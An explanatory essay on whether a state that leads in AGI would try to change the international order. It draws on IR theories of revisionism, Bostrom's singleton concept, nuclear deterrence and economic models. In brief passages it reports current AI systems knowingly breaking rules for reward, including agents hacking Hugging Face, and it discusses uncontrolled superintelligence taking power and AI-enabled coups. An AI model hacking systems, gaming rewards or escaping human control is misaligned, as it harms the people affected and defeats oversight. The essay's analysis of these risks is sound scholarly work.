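# Would a state that leads in AGI try to change the international order?

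## What would it mean for an AGI leader to be revisionist?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build both, and some writers expect that the first country to succeed will gain enough power to remake world politics. Whether it would do so depends partly on the technology and partly on how dominant states behave, which international relations scholars have long debated. They call a state revisionist if it tries to change the international order, and a status quo state if it is content with that order. No country has yet held the kind of advantage that AGI might bring, so writers on the subject have to argue from theory, historical analogy or what governments say they want.

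Authors set the threshold for AGI at different levels. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. For world politics, the exact threshold probably matters less than what a system can do. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk, and preferred to look for systems that can automate large parts of research and development, work alone for long periods or shape military outcomes. A state might gain a strategic lead from such systems before anyone agreed to call them AGI.

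### Two ways to be revisionist

A hegemon is the dominant state in an international order, and a unipole is the only great power in its system. In the usual account, the hegemon defends the order because it wrote most of the rules, while a rising challenger wants to rewrite them. The word "revisionist" dates from the years between the world wars, when it described countries that opposed the Treaty of Versailles, according to an explainer in the Macau Daily Times.

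An AGI leader fits this account badly, because it might be the existing hegemon with a new source of power. Theory offers two answers for that case, but both are assumptions. Most theories of hegemony treat the United States as a status quo power, as an essay on the Duck of Minerva blog observes. Offensive realists, who think states always want more power, regard every state as revisionist and some as merely more capable.

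*Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?* (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019) criticises earlier scholars, who tended to place states on a single scale by how much each would sacrifice to change or defend the status quo. The paper argues that such a scale doesn't show what a state is unhappy about and has no clear place for a state that wants more military power in order to protect the existing rules. It therefore separates a state's attitude to the distribution of military power from its attitude to the rest of the order, which includes rules, institutions, territory and status. This produces four types of state.

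| | Content with the rules of the order | Wants to change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Content with the distribution of power** | Status quo | Reformist |
| **Wants to change the distribution of power** | Positionalist | Revolutionary |

America's allies in 2002 and 2003 were close to the status quo type. Several opposed the invasion of Iraq, largely to defend existing norms, but they did so through diplomacy and did not arm themselves against the United States. The Bush administration was closer to the reformist type, since it was content with the distribution of power but disliked some of the rules. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry accused it of trying to turn "momentary power advantages" into an order it would run.

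Cooley and colleagues use the princes of early modern Europe as their example of positionalists. These princes took every chance to extend their power in a world that accepted war as normal, so conquest changed who was strong without breaking the rules of the day. Japan before the Second World War was revolutionary. It began with limited attempts to improve its position and ended by challenging the whole order. The Loop's *China may be challenging the US-led international order* treats the Japan of 1926 to 1941 as the model case.

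These are ideal types, and real states fall somewhere between them and can shift over time. A state that at first wants only more military strength may find that international rules stand in its way, and turn against them too. For example, a government that sought AGI purely for its own safety could come to see the international order as an obstacle if it ran into export controls or an international limit on AI development.

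A state can also become more revisionist in one respect because it is conservative in the other. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* for the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, which he expects to bring a decisive military advantage, and to build a nonproliferation regime from that position. The purpose is to protect the free world, but the programme would greatly change the distribution of power and add an important new rule, so it belongs well away from the status quo corner of the table.

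The four types describe what states want, but an AGI lead could shift the distribution of power whether or not the leader wanted that. A state that became overwhelmingly strong by accident and kept every treaty it had signed would not count as revisionist, even though its neighbours would face a very different balance of power. The rules might also change. Robert Gilpin, whose work on hegemony Cooley and colleagues draw on, thought the distribution of power was the most important part of any order because the great powers set and enforce the rules. On his view, a large enough change in power would remove the balance that had supported the old rules.

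### Bostrom's two concepts

Some writers have in mind a change as large as world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the debate, defining it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition. The "it" in the definition can be any actor, not only a state, and the definition does not imply that the actor will use the advantage.

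*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A decisive strategic advantage therefore belongs to an actor, while a singleton is a way of organising the world, and either can exist without the other. A state with the advantage might decline to rule. A singleton could arise without conquest, for instance if every advanced society came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code spread that people had an interest in obeying and enforcing. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine would all be singletons.

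Bostrom says that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, above all arms races. The risk is that a bad one would have no outside check. When a state ruins its economy today, others overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours offer a better example. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom also warns that one nation's attempt to create a singleton by force, while others still had significant power, could itself be damaging and dangerous.

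A singleton is much stronger than a hegemon. In theories of hegemonic order, the leading state eventually declines as other economies grow faster and the cost of running the order rises. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. A singleton would also end what international relations scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a move from anarchy to hierarchy.

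Such a hierarchy need not be visible from day to day. Bostrom imagines a machine that does little except enforce a few background conditions. A state in the same position could perhaps leave borders, trade agreements and the United Nations as it found them, though other governments would keep these arrangements only for as long as it let them. A state that did this would be an extreme positionalist.

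### Being able to, wanting to and getting the chance

Bostrom's terms and the typology of revisionism come from separate literatures, though some work comes close to combining them. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony, and Rendall and colleagues analyse the dangers of a race for superintelligence in terms of the balance of power. Neither work seems to address whether the winner would be a status quo or a revisionist state, and no other published study is known to apply that distinction directly to an AGI leader. Calling such a leader revisionist is therefore an inference from the two literatures that nobody has tested.

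Discussions of "winning" the AI race tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a lead in AGI would give a state the power to revise the international order, whether the state would want to, and whether its rivals would let it get that far.

A state might gain the power to change the international order without wanting new rules. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow all others economically without aggression or breaching international norms, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. If so, a country would be unlikely to become dominant by accident. Its government would at some point have to decide to hold the others back, and that decision would reveal something about its aims.

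A government with revolutionary ambitions could lead in AGI and still be unable to carry them out. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects AGI to bring real military advantages but doubts that they would translate into hegemony. CNAS similarly argues that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

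The pursuit of AGI also does not show what a state would do with it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) considers what would happen once AGI looked less like a scientific mystery and more like an engineering project that money can speed up. States would then face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced. The paper concludes that these incentives would push states into all-out competition even if none of them had wanted AGI for offensive or hegemonic purposes. Racing is therefore weak evidence of revisionism, since states content with the existing order might race too.

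Rivals may act before they know whether an AGI leader is revisionist. States that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Some strategists now propose a form of AI deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

Anyone who predicts that an AGI leader will deliberately remake the international order must believe that the lead would give the state the power to do so, that the state would want to use that power, and that rivals would fail to stop it. If each condition had a 50 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. These numbers are only an illustration, and the estimates would affect one another, since a leader that looks eager to revise the order gives its rivals more reason to intervene.

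### Who would hold the advantage?

All of this assumes that a government controls the AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI at all, says the unstated premise of the race is that a state can control the AGI it develops, as with earlier technologies.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Proponents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" largely share these expectations about the speed and power of AI, but predict that people will lose control of it. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a large share of human work without giving anyone the means to prevail over everyone else. A state gains the power to reorder the world as it likes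 only under the dominance doctrine, which requires assuming that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control.

Even if they can, the operators might not be a government. Private companies are building these systems, and Amadori and colleagues note that a growing number, including Meta and Alibaba, explicitly aim for superintelligence. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". The terms "status quo state" and "revisionist state" don't fit a company well. A company could have strong views about who should hold power and under what rules, but those views might differ from its home government's.

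A small faction might also seize power in the leading state. Coups normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but Forethought describes a group that avoids this by having obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. An AI-enabled coup would also matter abroad. Under its present institutions, the United States would find it hard to pursue economic dominance single-mindedly, because its companies compete to sell technology abroad and many of its citizens would object to shutting out other democracies. A faction in full control could block the sales and ignore the objections, so the country's record as a status quo power would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Rendall and colleagues raise a related worry that Aschenbrenner's plan, though partly meant to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, could empower dictators inside the United States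 by giving the country a monopoly on superintelligence.

Finally, Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could itself take the top place in the new hierarchy. They note that present systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the investigations into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If control failed on a larger scale, the outcome would no longer depend on the foreign policy of the country that built the system. The past caution of great powers might also be a poor guide to how the system would act. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that artificial systems lack many of the restraints that keep people from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage, such as a reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

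## Could an AGI lead give one state the power to remake the order?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the answer depends on timing. He compares the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the time separating the leading project from the next one. If the takeoff is shorter than that gap, the leader will reach superintelligence before any rival's takeoff begins, and may be able to stop the others from catching up. If it is longer, several projects will go through it at once, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to stop the others.

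Suppose the leader is three months ahead of the runner-up. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader would finish about six weeks before the runner-up started. If it lasts two years, the runner-up would be three months behind for nearly all of that time, and any opponent the leader faced would have advanced AI of its own.

A common objection is that AI will not advance in such sudden jumps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied with historical cases in which a lead proved decisive even though technology advanced more gradually. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his main arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version. The timing argument is simplest, and probably strongest, if the takeoff is very fast.

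Public benchmarks can show roughly how far one model is behind another, but they leave out models that companies haven't released, and they don't measure national power. A state's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and how well its companies and armed forces use them. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could be much more powerful. A country that is three months behind on a benchmark also still has its army and any nuclear weapons it already had.

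### The military route

In a chapter of his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. Superintelligence, he argues, would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Once they had solved robotics, factories could run without human workers, and the leader could outproduce its rivals as well as outdesign them. Better sensors, autonomous weapons and mass-produced missile interceptors would then let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering heavy losses in return.

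Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with technology that he puts 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. The example shows how much a technological lead can matter between conventional armies, but it provides little evidence for the last step of the argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

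Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome of the AGI race than AGI itself, because the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives.

The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI and even superintelligence, as he argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which states usually had to do before nuclear weapons. That is why North Korea, with a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, is fairly safe from invasion even without a great power to protect it.

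Fearon compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one, as long as the weak state has a secure second strike, meaning it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. An AGI leader could escape the auction only by destroying a rival's whole arsenal at once or building a nearly perfect defence.

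Fearon doubts that it could do either. A disarming attack would need thousands of things to go right, and nobody could test the plan against the real target, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Even a plan with just 100 independent steps, each 99 percent likely to work, would have only about a 37 percent chance of success. Real steps would not be independent, and an attacker could build in some redundancy, but it would still need very high confidence in the plan before acting.

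The target would also respond. It could hide its forces better, deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find ways around missile defences. Russia has already developed new delivery systems, partly out of concern about American defences. Most of these countermeasures do not require AGI. To turn its designs into working weapons, the leader would have to build factories, settle disputes between parts of the armed forces and train people to use the weapons. Fearon expects this to take time, no matter how quickly the leader comes up with the designs.

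He concedes, however, that AGI could help a state conquer a non-nuclear country, or take territory that a nuclear rival does not regard as vital. He also concedes that it could weaken today's second-strike forces and set off a costly and dangerous arms race to restore them. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a rival's leaders, though he complains that policy discussion becomes pointless once people assume AGI could have any power that physics permits.

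### How fast could rivals adapt?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, largely agree with Fearon. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they say the key question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a nuclear arsenal could at times be unusually vulnerable. Winter-Levy cites a partial precedent from the Cold War, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough to make a disarming attack possible.

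Rivals might not notice such a period beginning if AI merely helped a state get more out of the intelligence it already collects. They would, however, see a huge new missile defence system going up and could start work on a response.

Even then, a leader would have to act on the information. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe someone who said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but have a much less clear idea of what would follow from losing an AI race. Presumably this would make many of them reluctant to risk a nuclear war, though that is a guess about psychology, and a more desperate or reckless leader might choose differently.

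Nuclear strategists also disagree, according to Winter-Levy, about how much of an arsenal an attacker would need to threaten. Most academics think that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that being able to destroy the other nine tenths would be worth little. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If that school is right, an AGI leader could gain bargaining power over nuclear rivals well before it could disarm them.

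In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more pessimistic about deterrence. He thinks the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physics has. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker can always overwhelm a defence by building more missiles. He expects AI to automate much of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive, and to cut its cost tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then build surveillance and missile defence on a scale no country could afford before. A rival that tried to keep up by building more weapons would spend more on each one than the leader spent on countering it.

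His numbers do not quite support this. To show the balance tipping, he supposes that interceptors fall to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall from his starting price of $10 million, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. Equal prices could still favour the leader if its economy were much larger, but then the military argument would depend on the economic one.

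Cheap hardware would not solve Fearon's testing problem either, because an attacker could buy more equipment but still could not rehearse the attack. Pimpale's argument does weaken the idea that a lagging state can always restore its deterrent if it tries. But the argument requires the rival to stay far behind in AI for years while the leader builds enormous systems. A gap of a few months between models would not be enough on its own.

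Fearon's side seems to have the stronger argument if takeoff is gradual. A very fast takeoff is harder to judge, and Lalwani accepts that it could change the conclusion. But a state does not need to be able to disarm Russia or China to change the international order. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AGI leader might be able to coerce many of those that also lack nuclear-armed allies. A secure second strike also does little to protect rules on matters such as trade or technology, since few governments would risk a nuclear war over them.

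### The economic route

A state might also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives two arguments that an AGI leader could do this, and he calls both speculative.

The first argument starts from the fact that economies today grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. AGI might change this because a country could spend its output on more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and they would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy.

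If two economies have sizes of 1.0 and 0.8, and each one's annual growth rate is 5 percent times its size, the larger initially grows at 5 percent and the smaller at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same exponential rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 1.25 |

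The lead grows slowly at first and then very quickly. By year 18 the larger economy is growing at 50 percent a year and the smaller at about 14 percent. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 20, so it can only apply before some physical limit takes over. Davidson himself notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

The simple version also assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other. If they trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and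 a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. That figure is correct if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third of its current level, but thinks a leader might accept that if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster. Members of a dominant bloc might also worry that, after the bloc outgrew the outsiders, some members would outgrow the rest. Davidson takes this worry less seriously for a single country, whose government could stop part of it from breaking away, or for a bloc that shares an ideology.

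His main doubt is that followers can copy technology without paying to invent it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. An American lead in AGI might even spread production abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would be in Germany. He therefore sets the condition that the leader keep its technology from spreading.

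His second argument concerns resources that nobody yet controls, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an overwhelming economic advantage. It is less clear how a country would get that far. If each state claimed resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of them and be no more dominant than before. But a country already far ahead could use the resources to make a temporary lead permanent. This might well mean revising the international order, since the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming sovereignty over the moon and other celestial bodies.

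### When does an early lead last?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses a formal model to study when an early lead would last. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Copying and the follower's own investment tend to narrow the gaps.

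When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations decide whether the lead grows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

If λx and λz are negative, they are the rates at which each gap would close on its own. β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens its use. The lead fades only if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year on its own, λx × λz is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing, even though the follower copies just as quickly.

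The lead can also grow because better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it (λx is positive). Sytsma treats this as a form of intelligence explosion.

Since nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of between three months and two years, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. In every combination of head start and investment speed, the blocs moved back towards parity in roughly a fifth of runs, but a longer head start made the other outcomes more extreme. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs the gap was still growing at the end, but the leader was only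 about 30 percent richer on average.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges used, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. This implies that the gap reached a hundredfold in nearly 80 percent of runs with self-reinforcing AI progress and only about 5 percent of the others. The lower figure is more relevant for anyone who doubts that a leader's AI progress would reinforce itself faster than others could copy it.

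The cause of the gap also affects whether a follower could limit it. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's technology and hardware once the leader is five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

The model leaves out alliances and most political responses. It also assumes that AI can do any human job and that people can rely on it and control it. Relaxing the assumption about jobs would not rule out lasting dominance, though Sytsma expects it to change the timing.

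Sytsma cautions that economic dominance would not automatically let the leading state coerce others. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, ten times the gap in Sytsma's extreme cases, and still cannot make the North give way on issues it cares about. But North Korea has very little influence over the rules of world trade or finance. An AGI leader might reduce its rivals to a similar position, safe from invasion but with little say in how the rest of the world is run.

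### Turning capability into power

Both routes work only if a state can put AGI to good use. CNAS points out that an AGI system would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Even a government with the best model in the world might find an older weapon or a human official better for some purposes.

CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, new military capabilities, influence over the global information environment, the political effects that follow from AGI, and large-scale misalignment or loss of control. Some of these could weaken the leading country. The first country to deploy AGI might also be the first to lose control of it, or AGI's effects on jobs and politics might leave that country's government too divided to do much abroad.

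Influence over information might be the easiest way to change the order without confronting another nuclear power. If people and governments around the world came to depend on one country's AI systems, that country could shape what they read and which technical standards they followed. In response to this possibility, CNAS recommends that the United States limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and leaves them free to make their own choices.

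## Would a dominant state use its advantage to change the order?

The best evidence on how a state behaves once no other can match it comes from the United States after the Cold War. In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis was puzzled to find it acting more like a revolutionary power. He argued that it should be "the quintessential status quo power", because a hegemon contributes more than its share to running the international order but also gets more out of it. The United States, for example, has the dollar's central place in world finance and can block most political initiatives that would harm it.

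For about a decade, the United States had behaved as the theory predicts. Jervis describes the first President Bush and President Clinton as supporters of the status quo who used force mainly to reverse shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A leaked 1992 Pentagon draft set the goal of preventing any peer competitor from arising, which was ambitious but still conservative because it aimed to preserve the existing distribution of power.

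After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush adopted a different doctrine. Under this doctrine, peace could last only if all important states were democracies, and the United States had to strike some threats before they matured. On this view, world politics would change drastically in any case, so the United States should be the one to change it.

### Why a hegemon might want change

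Jervis doesn't think the attacks fully explain the new doctrine. He argues that terrorists cannot do great damage without nuclear weapons or deadly contagious diseases, so the doctrine was out of proportion to the threat. He attributes much of it to the country's position as a hegemon.

A dominant state may try to change the order partly because it has the opportunity. Without a peer rival, it can turn its attention elsewhere, and American leaders could easily believe that there would never be a better time to remake the world in their own image.

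A state's interests also grow with its power. Events in any region can hurt a state with commitments around the world, so it starts to see threats in disturbances that a weaker state would ignore. Jervis compares this to the problem of frontiers. Rome never established stable ones, and Britain's trading posts in Africa and Asia drew it into further expansion, partly because it struggled to keep order around them. Each advance created a new frontier with threats beyond it. For the United States, the frontier was ideological, between the democracies and everyone else.

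A hegemon also has reason to resist international law, because the law applies the same rules to everyone and a hegemon sees its own role as special. This is true even though powerful states write most of the law and it makes it easier to get other countries to comply. The Bush administration claimed a right to wage preventive war that it denied to other states. It also rejected the International Criminal Court, because American forces took on the most difficult operations, which could have exposed them to prosecution there. Jervis doubts that a hegemon with such ambitions could live by any fixed set of rules.

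An AGI leader might feel all of these pressures, and the problem of frontiers could be worse. Jervis thought Americans exaggerated terrorism partly because few other dangers were left to compare it with, but an AGI leader's fears might be justified. If a rival, or even a small group, could build a dangerous superintelligence, any large data centre outside the leader's control would be a possible threat, and the leader would have a reason to police computing everywhere. It would probably also want an exemption so that it could keep running the kind of system it forbade others to build. This extrapolates a long way from a theory about conventional hegemony, but it shows how a leader that did not seek conquest could still demand large changes to the international order.

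Jervis also thinks leaders and ideology matter. Before the attacks Bush had few firm views on foreign policy, and those were fairly traditional. Within days he was committed to preventive action and to spreading democracy. Jervis attributes this partly to Bush's attraction to certainty and grand gestures, and even more to his religious belief that people and societies can be transformed. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had very different personalities but helped shape the same doctrine. Jervis explains this by an American tradition, associated with Woodrow Wilson, of believing that democracies are peaceful and that other societies will become liberal once their oppressors are gone. He therefore expected part of the impulse behind the doctrine to outlast Bush.

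In a later article, *Unipolarity* (Jervis, 2009), he argued more generally that realist theory allows for both a unipole that seeks further expansion and one that maintains the system, and that predicting which to expect also requires looking at the particular country, its leaders and the period. If he is right, there may be no good general answer for "an AGI leader", though there might be one for the United States or China under a given government.

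### How much depends on strategy?

Nuno Monteiro, another political scientist, reached a similar view through a different argument. In *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011), he argues that unipolarity describes how power is distributed and does not determine how the strongest state uses it. That state might try to preserve the world's borders, political alignments and distribution of power, which he calls defensive dominance. It might instead try to change at least one of these in its own favour (offensive dominance) or let others change them (disengagement). It can also use different strategies in different regions. In Monteiro's reading, the United States pursued offensive dominance in the Middle East and defensive dominance in Europe and East Asia from late 2001 to 2005, and largely stayed out of Africa.

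Monteiro expects a new unipole to start with some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances and faces few outside constraints on trying to remake the international system. Opposition at home and the burden of its wars may later lead it to disengage. Jervis likewise doubted that Americans would go on supporting a campaign to spread democracy if it became a heavy burden and produced hostile governments. These limits might be weaker for a state that leads in AGI. If machines did most of the fighting and the economy was growing very fast, a war would burden the public much less.

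By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. The great powers of 1816 to 1945 spent 18 percent of their years at war, and the two superpowers of the Cold War spent 16 percent.

These figures are weak evidence that dominance makes a state aggressive, because they cover a single country and the war years are bunched. By Monteiro's dates, the United States was at war in only two of the eleven years from 1990 to 2000 (1991 and 1999), or about 18 percent, which matches the earlier multipolar average. It was then at war in every year from 2001 to 2011. It was the only great power throughout, so its dominance alone can't explain the change. The attacks of 2001 and the strategy chosen in response are more likely explanations. Time at war is also a poor measure of revisionism, because a war can defend the existing order, as the 1991 war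 did by restoring Kuwait's borders.

In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2014), he recommends that the United States pursue defensive dominance while leaving other major powers room to grow economically. Trying to contain their growth would give them more reason to build up their armed forces and challenge it. An AGI leader would find this advice hard to follow, at least if Forethought is right that economic dominance requires keeping the technology from spreading.

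Monteiro's theory applies only while other states keep some freedom of action. A state with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could take that freedom away, so the American record since 1990 is more useful for predicting what a state would do with a large AGI lead than with an overwhelming one.

### The case for restraint

Ikenberry made the classic argument for restraint in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. He argued that a victor can gain by limiting its own power. If it joins institutions that bind it along with everyone else, weaker states have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them. They become more willing to accept its leadership, so it can rely less on coercion. Rules that suit it may also survive after its power has faded. His main example is the order the United States built after 1945.

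Monteiro objects that this is evidence about the United States and not about unipoles in general, since the institutions Ikenberry describes date from the start of the Cold War. The United States accepted limits on its own power when it wanted allies against the Soviet Union. By 2006, when it had no such rival, it was resisting some of the rules that Ikenberry's argument implies it would welcome.

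The argument also applies less well to AGI if the leader expects its lead to keep growing. A victor that expects others to catch up has a good reason to lock in moderate rules while it can, but this leader would have less reason to do so. A leader therefore seems most likely to bind itself to such rules early on, when it is unsure how long its lead will last and still depends on allies for chips and factories.

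A dominant state could restrain its use of power and still change the international order. After 1945 the United States limited how it used its power, but it also changed the rules a great deal by helping to create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO.

### The nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence to this period. Bostrom discusses the monopoly in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether a power with a decisive strategic advantage would form a singleton.

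He describes two ways in which the United States might have tried. It could have built up its arsenal and then destroyed, or threatened to destroy, the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The gentler way was to bargain for a strong international authority with its own nuclear monopoly.

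The United States tried a version of the second in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. No great power could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

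Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back even with a decisive advantage:

- They get less and less benefit from each extra unit of most resources, so world domination may not be worth a large gamble.
- They may regard some acts as wrong whatever the result.
- They may be unsure that the plan would work.
- Members of a group that seizes power have to worry that a smaller group among them will do the same again.
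- A takeover can be very expensive in lives, money and reputation.

An artificial agent could value resources without limit, follow no moral prohibitions and have no internal factions. But a government that kept control of its AI would still be made up of people, so most of the listed reasons for restraint would apply to it.

The last reason is less secure. Dialogue Review suggests that an American bid for world control in the 1940s might have lacked public support and would have been hugely expensive. Bostrom thinks a first strike would be much more tempting to a state that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. He is not sure there would even be a convincing moral objection if that state meant to set up a fair world government.

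The American nuclear monopoly is reasonable evidence that a democracy will pass up a horrifying and uncertain war of conquest, but weak evidence about a state that could get its way with little loss or risk. Dialogue Review credits "quintessentially human considerations" with holding the United States back, but there were military reasons too. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and Monteiro does not count those years as unipolar because the Soviet Union had clear conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. A war might have killed millions of people and lost much of Europe, and still failed to produce a singleton.

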